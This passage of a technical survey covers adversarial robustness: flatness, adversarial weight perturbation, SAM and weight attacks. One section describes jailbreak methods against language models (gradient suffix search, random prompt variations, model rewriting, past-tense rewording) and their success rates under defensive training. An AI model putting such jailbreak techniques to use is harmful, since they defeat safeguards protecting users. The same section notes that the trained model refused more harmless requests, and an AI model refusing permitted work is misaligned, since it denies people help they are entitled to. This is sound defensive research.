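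The three increasing gaps can't be used to test this account, because any three increasing numbers would yield two factors like the 2.5 and 2.2 measured here. The fourth gap could have provided a test, since multiplying the factors would give the standard network a robust gap of about 10.45% × 2.2, or 23%. Its measured gap is 0, but Xiao and colleagues exclude this case because the network fails on all the attacked training images. Excluding it is reasonable, since an upper bound permits a gap of zero, but the account then remains untested.

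The formulas also do not match the factor of 2.2. Dividing the adversarial C by the standard one gives (1 + ε/B) · h√log L. For a 19-layer network on CIFAR images, h is at least 3,072, so the ratio is more than 5,000. Nearly all of this comes from the width h, which appears because the two bounds rest on different proofs and remains in the adversarial bound even at ε = 0. If both bounds used the same proof, the ratio would be 1 + ε/B, or about 1.03 when pixels lie between 0 and 1. That would raise the standard gap from 26.34% to 27.2%, far short of the robust gap of 58.90%.

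W may instead account for part of the second rise. Xiao and colleagues compute the adversarially trained network's margin on attacked images, but the relevant margins for its standard gap are those on clean images, which are larger. W is therefore smaller for the standard gap than for the robust gap, even though the weights are the same.

The evidence on the norms themselves is more consistent. Across 88 models covering several VGG depths and two datasets, adversarial training produced larger values of W than standard training. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, reduced both the norms and the robust gap.

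Stronger weight decay, however, narrows the gap partly by making the network less accurate. Xiao and colleagues varied weight decay from 0.001 to 0.009. The gap was smallest at intermediate values, but robust training error rose as weight decay increased. At 0.009 the network learned nothing, with 90% error on both training and new images. Robust accuracy on new images was highest at 0.0005, below this range. The lowest weight norm they report within the range, apparently after division by the margin, was 6.01 × 10¹², still three times the value for standard training.

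Xiao and colleagues suspect that a network needs large norms to fit attacked training images. If so, large norms may just show that the network has fitted those images closely, and reducing the norms would worsen the fit as well as shrink the gap. They note that confirming this would take larger experiments.

The adversarial C also implies that wider and deeper networks should have larger robust gaps, which Chu (2026) disputes in *Concave Certificates*. Chu bounds the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity by the largest average rise in loss that the attack can cause on the sample for any network in the class. The bound has no explicit dependence on width or depth, and Chu reports a classification experiment in which the difference did not grow sharply with width, depth or input dimension.

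Chu's limit can still depend on depth through the weights, because for a ReLU network it is ε times the product of the layers' norms. If each norm is 2, the product is 16 for four layers and 524,288 for nineteen. For a fixed ε, the limit also does not shrink as n grows. The experiment compares the complexities of whole classes, so it does not establish how the robust gap of a trained network changes with size. The CIFAR-100 results of Xiao and colleagues are weak evidence against a simple size penalty. With 50,000 images, VGG-19 reached 21% robust accuracy and the shallower VGG-16 reached 19%.

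### Measuring flatness under attack

Testing the flatness explanation requires measuring how the attacked loss changes as the weights w move. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* picks a random direction v in weight space and scales the part of v for each filter (the weights that produce one output channel) to the length of that filter. This removes the effect of rescaling single units. The paper then plots the attacked training loss at w + αv for a range of α, using PGD to generate new adversarial inputs for the moved weights at each α.

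Two earlier studies, by Prabhu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, looked for a link between flatness and robust generalization but did not find the expected one. They generated adversarial inputs once, for the original weights, and reused them for all the perturbed weights. These inputs are the worst ones only at the original weights (α = 0), so the plotted loss is correct at the centre but too low on both sides, which can make a sharp minimum look flat.

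The one-weight regression from the stability section shows how inaccurate this can be. The prediction is wx, the input and the target are both 1, and ε = 0.1. At w = 1, the attacker can choose x′ = 1.1 or x′ = 0.9, and either gives a loss of 0.01. Suppose the program saves x′ = 1.1 and then moves the weight to 0.9. The loss on the saved input falls to 0.0001, so the model appears more robust, but a new attack would choose x′ = 0.9 and find a loss of 0.036.

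With regenerated inputs, the loss curve in the CIFAR-10 run above stayed flat up to the best checkpoint, then grew steadily sharper as the robust generalization gap widened. The same pattern held for two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and under ℓ2 attacks. Across five training methods, the order from flattest to sharpest curve matched the order from smallest to largest gap, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the two rankings were unrelated.

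These comparisons judge sharpness from the shapes of plotted curves instead of a single number. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) defined scale-invariant numerical measures of flatness for both average and worst-case weight changes. They applied these measures to many more training methods, including weight decay, label noise and automatic data augmentation. Flatter minima were again associated with better robust generalization, and flatness decreased during robust overfitting.

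A measure based on cross-entropy also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a weight change in a two-class problem turns a margin of 2 into −1, which raises the cross-entropy by about 1.2. If all the network's scores were five times larger, the margin would go from 10 to −5 and the cross-entropy would rise by about 5. Both networks make the same predictions before and after the change, but the second looks four times sharper. Networks tend to become more confident as they fit their training data, which may partly explain why the curves sharpen during training.

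### What correlation across training runs can show

The learning rate may also explain the pattern. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent with learning rate α cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/α, so cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lets training settle in minima up to ten times sharper. A lower learning rate also lets the network fit its training images more closely, which widens the gap. The cut would therefore increase both sharpness and the gap even if sharpness had no effect on generalization.

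The timing fits this explanation. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also tested two schedules that lower the learning rate gradually. The gap began to widen after about epoch 120 with one schedule and epoch 175 with the other, but the learning rates at those points were similar, about 0.035 and 0.042 according to the schedules' formulas. Sharpness increased along with the gap in both runs.

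Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found the same kind of confounding on clean data. They tested many scale-invariant measures of sharpness, mostly on transformers. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization, but it did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some experiments and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper minima even had lower error on data from a different distribution. These results concern clean error, so they do not refute the correlation measured under attack, but they make it risky to assume that it holds for other architectures and training settings.

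One reply is that the earlier measures were wrong for transformers. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that attention layers have more symmetries than rescaling. Such a layer multiplies two weight matrices, so transforming one and applying the inverse to the other changes the weights but not the output. They define a sharpness measure that ignores all such changes, and report that it correlates strongly with generalization in transformers. The Rényi measure in the PAC-Bayes section is another attempt at a better measure. With several measures available, though, a correlation is more convincing if researchers choose the measure before they see the results.

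Correlations within one training run are weaker evidence than they look, because successive checkpoints are not independent and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Comparisons between methods avoid this problem, but the methods also differ in how closely they fit the training images. Early stopping, for example, gave the flattest minimum of the five methods but fitted those images much less closely than a full run did.

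A correlation that persists across datasets and architectures can be useful for prediction, but it can't show that flattening a minimum would improve the network. A better test would compare runs with the same learning rate and robust training accuracy but different flatness. Methods such as AWP change flatness directly, which provides stronger evidence. However, AWP also makes the weights in the deeper layers smaller, so an improvement could come from the smaller weights as well as from flatness.

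### Adversarial training of language models

Robust generalization takes a different form in language models, where an attacker wants a prompt that makes the model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. A slight change of wording may be enough. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods find strong perturbations of their training prompts but train on too few kinds of prompt. A model can then resist an elaborate optimized attack but still comply when someone rewrites the same request in the past tense.

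The baseline, continuous adversarial training, perturbs the numerical vectors that represent the words of a prompt. The proposed method, DAT, does the same but starts from a wider set of prompts. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, creates them by taking a harmful answer and generating prompts that might have led to it. The table gives each attack's success rate against Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests.

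| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the prompt, and Best-of-N tries many random variations of the prompt. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. Continuous adversarial training stops the first two attacks almost completely but barely affects the third. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbing them has nearly the opposite effect, so defending against all three attacks requires both kinds of training.

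These figures are error rates under attack on new requests, which correspond to R(ε,0), rather than generalization gaps. They also have no definite ε, because Hu and colleagues set the perturbation radius to infinity and limit the attacker only by the number of steps. The theorems above therefore cannot apply to them.

Training on more prompts made models more resistant to inpainting, which succeeded 54% of the time with one diffusion prompt per harmful behaviour and 22% of the time with sixteen. The choice of prompts also mattered. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates per behaviour and compared training on the sixteen most effective with training on the sixteen least effective. Inpainting succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the most effective prompts and 61% after training on the least effective. Training on a single effective prompt gave 54%, so it protected the model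 better than sixteen ineffective ones. Extra data therefore helped mainly when it resembled the prompts that an attacker would use.

This test favours DAT, because the inpainting attack and the training prompts come from the same kind of generator. Other attacks give a fairer comparison. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded 13% of the time under continuous adversarial training and 8% under DAT, while GCG's success rate rose from 4% to 8%. With only 100 requests, either difference could be due to chance. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to 0%, too large a drop to be chance. However, the DAT-trained model also complied with fewer harmless requests on a standard test, 46% instead of 54%, so part of its resistance may come from refusing more often.

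## Adversarial weight perturbation as a training method

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tests the flatness explanation more directly than a correlation, because it deliberately flattens the minimum and leaves the rest of adversarial training almost unchanged. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), and several later methods modify it.

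### One training step

AWP minimizes R̂_shared(ε,r), the joint sample risk with one weight change v for all examples. The loss is cross-entropy, and v obeys the layer-relative limit ‖v_l‖ ≤ r‖w_l‖. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. It attacks each image with ten PGD steps at the current weights w.
2. It holds the altered images fixed, computes the gradient g of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves each layer by v_l = r‖w_l‖ · g_l/‖g_l‖.
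3. It computes the gradient again at w + v and takes an ordinary training step from there.
4. It subtracts v.

The perturbation v cancels out of the final weights. It matters only because it determines where the program computes the gradient:

w ← w − α · (gradient of the batch loss at w + v).

For example, take the network with output w₂·ReLU(w₁x) from the first section, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.6, squared loss, input 1 and target 1. Let ε = 0.1, r = 0.01 and α = 0.01. The network outputs 1.2, which is too high, so the attacker raises the input to 1.1. The output becomes 1.32 and the loss 0.1024. The gradient is 0.422 for w₁ and 1.408 for w₂. Both are positive, so AWP raises each weight by 1%, to 2.02 and 0.606, and the loss rises to 0.1201.

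With v added to the weights, the gradient is (0.462, 1.540). The training step moves the weights to (2.0154, 0.5906), and subtracting v leaves (1.9954, 0.5846). Plain adversarial training would have reached (1.9958, 0.5859), so AWP's step is about 9% longer.

For small r, the weight perturbation raises the loss by about r Σ_l ‖w_l‖‖g_l‖. In the example, this estimate is 0.0169, close to the true rise of 0.0177. AWP therefore acts much like a penalty on the size of the weight gradient.

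The weight perturbation v changes the influence of some examples in a batch much more than others. With two classes and cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its margin has magnitude 1/(1 + e^margin). Lowering a margin from 5 to 3 increases this magnitude sevenfold, from 0.007 to 0.047, while lowering a margin from −1 to −3 increases it only from 0.73 to 0.95. AWP thus mostly strengthens the influence of examples that the network already classifies confidently, which have almost no influence in plain adversarial training.

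### Why the order matters, and what AWP protects

The program can attack each image separately because altering an image affects only its own loss, but it has to choose one weight perturbation v for the whole batch because v affects all the losses. It therefore cannot swap the two maximizations. Choosing v separately for each image would give the higher per-example risk instead.

The order also matters in practice because the attacks are approximate. The program finds the worst images for w, and they may no longer be the worst at w + v. It could attack the images again at w + v and repeat the cycle, but Wu, Xia and Wang found that a second and third round added little. Finding v in five or ten smaller steps instead of one also made almost no difference. The benefit of AWP therefore doesn't seem to depend on solving the inner problem accurately.

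One round of AWP adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven needed for ten PGD steps and a training step, a 9% increase. The measured increase in training time was about 8%.

AWP is meant to make networks robust to altered inputs, not altered weights. Users run the finished network with its unperturbed weights w, and all the accuracies below were measured under input attacks alone. Training against weight attacks does not guarantee robustness to them. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), an earlier version of the main paper by Tsai and colleagues, reports that simply adding PGD attacks on the weights to training did not produce networks that resist them.

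### Results on three image sets

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ attack, AWP raised the best robust accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 52.79% to 55.39%. Robust accuracy after the last epoch rose much more, from 44.44% to 54.73%. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports the 55.39% figure twice, once with radius r = 0.01 and once with r = 0.005, so it is unclear which radius produced it.

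The table shows AWP's results on all three image sets, with the change from plain adversarial training in brackets.

| Dataset and attack | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 59.12% (+5.76) | 55.87% (+11.38) | 93.85% (+1.67) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 55.39% (+2.60) | 54.73% (+10.29) | 82.00% (−3.57) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 30.71% (+3.49) | 30.28% (+9.46) | 54.19% (−2.14) |
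| SVHN, ℓ2 | 72.57% (+5.70) | 67.73% (+2.70) | 95.95% (+2.26) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 72.69% (+3.54) | 72.08% (+6.15) | 90.18% (+0.61) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 45.60% (+4.27) | 44.66% (+9.39) | 65.07% (+2.42) |

AWP nearly eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by only 0.66 points after the best checkpoint, compared with 8.35 points without AWP. The exception was SVHN, where accuracy with the ℓ2 attack fell by 4.84 points after the best checkpoint with AWP and by 1.84 points without it, although final accuracy was still higher with AWP.

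Clean accuracy fell only on the two CIFAR sets under the ℓ∞ attack. Wu, Xia and Wang suggest this is because the CIFAR photographs are more complicated than house numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy on the same photographs rose under the ℓ2 attack, which they describe as easier to resist.

### The size and direction of the perturbation

AWP clearly helped for r between about 0.001 and 0.01. At r = 0.02, it gave the flattest loss curve and the smallest robust gap of all the radii tested, but robust accuracy fell on both training and new images because a weight change that large makes the training images hard to fit. With early stopping, too, the smallest gap did not coincide with the highest robust accuracy.

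The direction of a weight perturbation matters more than its size. Wu, Xia and Wang also trained networks with random weight perturbations, which flattened the loss curve only at r = 0.6 and above. Random perturbations had to be as large as the weights (r = 1) to match the flatness that AWP achieved at r = 0.005. Robust accuracy on new images barely changed for random perturbations up to r = 0.3, but had begun to fall by r = 0.6.

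Random steps affect the loss less than gradient steps because the network has so many weights. With k weights, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√k. The ResNet has about 11.2 million weights, so a small random step changes the loss about 3,300 times less than a step of the same length along the gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Large random steps do raise the loss, mainly through its curvature, but steps that large also damage the network.

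AWP also shrinks the weights in deeper layers, but a comparison with other remedies suggests that smaller weights alone would not have been enough. All runs below use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ attack.

| Added to adversarial training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 51.95% | 48.76% | 82.77% |
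| ℓ2 penalty on weights | 51.60% | 47.37% | 81.05% |
| Cutout (hides a patch of each image) | 52.78% | 50.37% | 80.99% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 52.87% | 49.76% | 78.76% |
| AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% |

Each of the other remedies reduced overfitting, but none raised the best robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the two weight penalties lowered it. The comparison makes weight size a less likely explanation, but it doesn't fully separate flatness from weight size, because shrinking all the weights is not the same as shrinking those in the deeper layers.

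### Separating AWP from extra data and larger networks

AWP can be added to other forms of adversarial training by replacing cross-entropy with their loss. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for WideResNets, which are larger than the ResNet-18, with r = 0.005. MART gives more weight to misclassified examples. RST uses the TRADES loss and adds 500,000 unlabelled images, which a normally trained network labels first.

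| Method | Extra data | Without AWP | With AWP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | No | 52.60% | 54.04% | +1.44 |
| TRADES | No | 53.08% | 56.17% | +3.09 |
| MART | No | 51.10% | 54.23% | +3.13 |
| Pre-training | Yes | 54.92% | 57.39% | +2.47 |
| RST | Yes | 59.53% | 60.05% | +0.52 |

For plain adversarial training, AWP added 2.04 points under 20-step PGD but only 1.44 under AutoAttack.

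Comparing TRADES with RST separates AWP's effect from that of the extra data. The extra images alone raised accuracy by 6.45 points, even though RST used a shallower network, and AWP alone raised it by 3.09 points. If the two gains added up, RST with AWP would reach 62.6%, but it reached 60.05%. Much of AWP's benefit thus seems to overlap with that of more data, as expected if both mainly reduce overfitting. Pre-training did not reduce AWP's gain nearly as much, so the overlap depends on how the network uses the data.

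In 2020 these networks ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard, both with and without extra data. Later results overtook them. Jin and colleagues list published AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, including the following:

| Network | Generated images | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AWP, WideResNet-34-10 (2020) | None | 56.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | None | 57.2% |
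| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 (2021) | 1 million | 60.7% |
| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 (2022) | 1 million | 61.0% |

A WideResNet's weight count grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, which are the two numbers in its name. The WideResNet-70-16 has about five times as many weights as the AWP network, but its accuracy was only one point higher. A shallower network trained with a million images from a diffusion model, which generates new pictures resembling the training set, had a lead of more than four points. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so these differences only roughly estimate the effects of size and data. The list covers CIFAR-10 results up to 2023, so it doesn't show where AWP ranks today.

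### Perturbing only for well-fitted examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, asked which examples AWP needs. They grouped the attacked training images by loss and chose the weight perturbation using one group at a time. Images with a low loss were enough to stop robust overfitting, while images with a high loss did not stop it and lowered robust accuracy. This fits the calculation above, where the perturbation mainly restores the influence of examples that the network already fits well.

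Robust weight perturbation changes the weights to raise the loss only on images whose loss is below a threshold. It takes up to ten steps and stops early once every image in the batch is above the threshold. On CIFAR-10 the best threshold was 1.7, a loss at which the network gives the correct class a probability of 18%. A threshold of zero would give plain adversarial training, and an infinite one would give adversarial weight perturbation. Early in training most losses are above the threshold, so the method rarely perturbs the weights.

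For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached a best accuracy of 58.55% under 20-step PGD, compared with 55.54% for AWP. Yu and colleagues trained the AWP network themselves, so its accuracy also confirms the original result. On a WideResNet, the method led AWP by 4.30 points under PGD but only 0.84 under the C&W attack, which targets the margin instead of the cross-entropy. Most of that lead therefore depended on which loss the attacker used. Combined with TRADES, the method gained more under C&W (2.15 points) than under PGD (1.25 points).

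Yu and colleagues also varied AWP's radius from one eighth to eight times its usual value. Small perturbations helped somewhat, and large ones lowered robust accuracy. They conclude that robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes are not mutually beneficial, because a network must use some of its capacity to resist weight changes. In their view, AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. This is compatible with the rise in the best accuracy, since a network that overfits less can benefit from more training after the learning rate falls.

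### Cheaper training and smaller networks

Single-step adversarial training replaces the ten PGD steps with one, which saves most of the computation. But it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, where the network withstands the single-step attack but loses its accuracy under PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) attributes this to shortcuts that let the network withstand the weak attack without becoming robust. Lin's remedy, first published in 2024, disrupts these shortcuts by adapting the weight perturbation to each layer. Its purpose is to prevent a collapse during training, whereas AWP uses weight perturbation to narrow the robust generalization gap, which grows slowly.

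*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues for suppressing only the outliers among the weights. It reports that making all the weights robust limits how well the network can fit. AWP limited fitting in the same way when its radius was too large.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to pruning. Some pruning methods give every weight an importance score and keep only the highest-scoring weights, so a small change in the scores can change which weights are kept. S2AP perturbs the scores in the direction that most raises the robust loss, limiting the size of the perturbation relative to each layer as AWP does, and trains the scores to withstand the perturbation. It then fine-tunes the remaining weights with AWP.

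On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights removed reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.86% for the original pruning method, HARP. With another method, HYDRA, and 95% of the weights removed, accuracy rose from 42.95% to 44.21%, but this gain is about as large as the variation between HYDRA's runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.38 points before the change. These comparisons change both the pruning and the fine-tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of perturbing the scores.

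### Adding second-order weight statistics

S2O, Jin and colleagues' method, penalizes correlations between weights, as described in the section on PAC-Bayes bounds. Measuring these correlations directly would take several terabytes of memory for a layer with 1,000 units, so S2O estimates them from how the layer's inputs vary together. It does this only for the last layer to save time, but still increased the time per epoch by 19%, more than twice AWP's overhead.

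The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for S2O and AWP, separately and together.

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, PGD | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.81% | 48.6% | 56.82% | 52.7% |
| TRADES + S2O | 55.20% | 49.5% | 58.34% | 54.1% |
| TRADES + AWP | 56.18% | 51.7% | 59.67% | 56.2% |
| TRADES + AWP + S2O | 57.29% | 52.4% | 61.12% | 55.9% |

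AWP helped more than S2O in every column. Adding S2O to AWP raised accuracy under PGD on both networks but slightly lowered the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, however, adding S2O raised a WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy from 28.5% to 29.9%. Like AWP with RST, S2O added little when training used much more data. With a million generated images, it improved a CIFAR-10 network only from 61.0% to 61.4%.

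Varying the strength of the penalty gives another example of the gap shrinking without a gain in robustness. A ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training had a robust gap of 9.56 points under PGD and an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.1%. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the gap fell to 8.17 points and AutoAttack accuracy rose to 48.5%. The gap was smallest at a strength of 0.3, at 5.12 points, but AutoAttack accuracy was only 46.5%. Accuracy under PGD was still 1.5 points above the baseline at that strength, so testing with PGD alone would have suggested that the stronger penalty helped.

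### Input robustness from SAM alone

AWP combines adversarial training with the weight perturbation of SAM. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) found that SAM makes networks more robust to altered inputs even though it trains only on clean ones. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) extended this work and proposed an explanation. A layer computes Wx, so changing either W or x alters its output. If later layers can tolerate the effect of changing W, they may also tolerate the effect of changing x.

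**Derivation.** For a fully connected first layer, this idea leads to an exact statement, which is not a published theorem. Suppose an attacker adds δ to an input x. The weight change

V = W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖²

has the same effect on that input, because (W₁ + V)x = W₁(x + δ). The Euclidean length of V is ‖W₁δ‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖W₁‖₂ε/‖x‖ for an ℓ2 attack of radius ε. A relative weight radius r therefore covers every ℓ2 input attack with ε ≤ r‖x‖, and

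R(ε,0) ≤ R_each(0,r)

if this holds for every input. For a CIFAR image of length 27.7, r = 0.005 covers ε = 0.14, or about 35/255. The usual ℓ2 radius of 128/255 would need r = 0.018.

The inequality requires a separate weight change for each example, since V depends on x and δ. SAM normally shares one change across a batch, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The first layer of an image network is also usually a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position and so cannot produce every V. The derivation makes it plausible that SAM provides some input robustness, but it doesn't establish how much.

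Zhang and colleagues analyse a simpler model, a linear classifier with one strong feature and N weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, and a small attack cannot change its sign. Each weak feature has mean η in the direction of the label and standard deviation 1, so an attack can easily reverse its average effect. The weight on the strong feature, divided by the total weight on the weak ones, is then

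- ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2Nη) after standard training;
- ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2N(η − ε)) after adversarial training with ε < η;
- about 1 + (2/3)r² times the standard value after SAM with a small radius r.

With p = 0.9, N = 100 and η = 0.2, the standard ratio is 0.055. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 doubles it, while SAM with r = 0.1 raises it by less than 1%. SAM would need r = 1.22 to match adversarial training, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

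The SAM formula also depends on fixing the scale of the weights. Otherwise, training could make the perturbation negligible by scaling up all the weights, without changing any predictions. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of SAM's effect than for its size.

The effect is considerable in experiments, though the attacks are weak, with an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 instead of the usual 128/255. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for a PreAct ResNet-18 at this radius. For SAM, r is the total length of the weight change.

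| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, r = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, r = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy by 20 points without lowering clean accuracy, but ℓ2 adversarial training raised it by 53 points. Adding AWP to ℓ2 adversarial training gave 86.3% robust and 89.7% clean accuracy, both slightly higher than with ℓ2 adversarial training alone. SAM's benefit also varied with the architecture. At r = 0.1, it added 11.9 points for the ResNet-18 but only 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for DeiT, a vision transformer.

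SAM also lowered the success rate of word-substitution attacks on a small language model that classifies film reviews, from 22.7% to 17.1% for one attack and from 84.1% to 74.5% for another.

Zhang and colleagues propose SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness. But the adversarial training in the table uses much stronger attacks than the test does, so it loses more clean accuracy than necessary. They also adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks with an ℓ2 radius of only 16/255. This gave 74.3% clean and 57.9% robust accuracy, compared with 77.8% and 30.1% for SAM at r = 0.5, so mild adversarial training almost doubled robust accuracy while losing 3.5 points of clean accuracy. SAM is therefore attractive mainly when even that loss is too much, or when the extra PGD passes take too much compute.

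## Training and testing against simultaneous attacks on inputs and weights

Unlike AWP, the training methods of Tsai and colleagues are meant to protect networks whose stored weights change after training. The researchers trained small networks and tested them against simultaneous attacks on inputs and weights.

### The joint PGD attack

The joint attack starts from the clean images and the trained weights. At each step, it computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to both, moves every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the results to the two balls. The attack takes 100 steps, enough for a weight to move by 0.05. Tsai and colleagues repeat it for many combinations of ε and r, and summarize a network's test accuracy over all of them with the area under the accuracy curve (AUC).

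An attack that moves inputs and weights together can miss the worst combination. Suppose a one-weight model has the margin wx, with w = x = 0.05, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Both gradients are positive, so the attack lowers both numbers until they reach 0, where the gradients vanish and the attack stops at a margin of 0. The worst case is w = −0.05 and x = 0.15, with a margin of −0.0075. A random start would usually avoid this problem, but the published procedure starts at the unperturbed point. Like any gradient attack, this procedure gives only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy.

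### Penalties built from the margin theorems

The training method adds two penalties to the usual loss:

cross-entropy + λ_x·P_x + λ_w·P_w.

P_w limits how much the margin can change when only the weights are attacked, and P_x is the part that Theorem 2, which covers joint attacks, adds for the input attack. For each example, the program uses the largest value over the wrong classes. Both penalties are explicit formulas, so training needs no inner attack on the weights. The flaw in the multi-layer theorem matters less here because a penalty can discourage sensitivity even if it isn't a valid bound.

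P_x also includes the weight radii, which make it larger. At ε = 0.3 and r = 0.02, even a network with all-zero weights would have a P_x of about 20, so the coefficients have to be small.

Tsai and colleagues compared five training methods on MNIST, one of them at two settings. The network has four layers and 110,912 weights.

| Method | Inputs in training | Penalties | Training radii |
|---|---|---|---|
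| Standard | Clean | None | None |
| Weight perturbation | Clean | λ_x = λ_w = 0.25 | ε = 0.01, r = 0.01 |
| AT | PGD | None | ε = 0.09 |
| AT + weight penalty, first setting | PGD | λ_w = 0.0003 | ε = 0.08 |
| AT + weight penalty, second setting | PGD | λ_w = 0.005 | ε = 0.03 |
| Joint penalties | Clean | λ_x = λ_w = 0.02 | ε = 0.3, r = 0.02 |

Adversarial training on inputs alone left the network less robust to weight changes than standard training did. The weight-perturbation network was only slightly more robust to input attacks than the standard one, even though its loss included a small input penalty. The best network overall combined adversarial training with the weight penalty, and its AUC was about 24% higher than with adversarial training alone. It also performed better than the network trained on clean inputs with joint penalties, which suggests that penalizing input sensitivity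 is a poor substitute for training on real input attacks.

The 24% improvement may not come from the weight penalty alone. Both networks with that penalty were trained at a smaller input radius than plain AT, which changes how accuracy varies over the grid. The comparison of AT with standard training has a similar problem, because the two methods used different optimization settings. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the joint test.

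### Why input robustness need not carry over to weights

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proves that input changes within some ball can compensate for every weight change up to a given size, and vice versa. It concludes that stability to one kind of change brings stability to the other. This may not contradict the MNIST result, because the radius of the required ball depends on the data and the network's derivatives, and may be much larger than the ε used in training.

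A rough calculation for the MNIST network shows how large the effect of a weight attack can be. The pixel values of a typical image add up to about 102, so an attacker who can change each weight by r = 0.01 can shift the weighted sum of each of the 128 first-layer units by 1.02. Together, these shifts have a Euclidean length of about 11.5. If the layer's spectral norm is 2, an input change must have a length of at least 5.8 to produce the same effect. Adversarial training with ε = 0.09 covers input changes no longer than 0.09 × 28, or about 2.5, so it gives no protection against this weight change.

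An independent study of larger networks supports the MNIST finding but does not replicate it, because it tested hardware errors rather than worst-case weight changes. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) simulated analog chips, including the small errors in their computations. On clean images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarially trained networks lost on average twice as much accuracy on these chips as standard networks did. Noise was also larger relative to the signal inside the adversarially trained networks.

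The chip's errors sometimes helped against input attacks. When the PGD attack used a larger ε than training did, adversarially trained networks were 5 to 10% more accurate on the simulated chip than on exact hardware. However, the attacker computed the altered images on an exact digital copy of the network. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker with access to the chip itself removed much of this kind of benefit.

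The evidence that training against weight perturbations also protects against input attacks is weaker. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2024) trained networks with a random 20% of the simulated memory devices stuck in the off state. On similarly faulty hardware, these networks were more accurate than ordinary ones under a one-step input attack. However, they were also more accurate without the attack, because they had been trained with the kind of faults used in the test.

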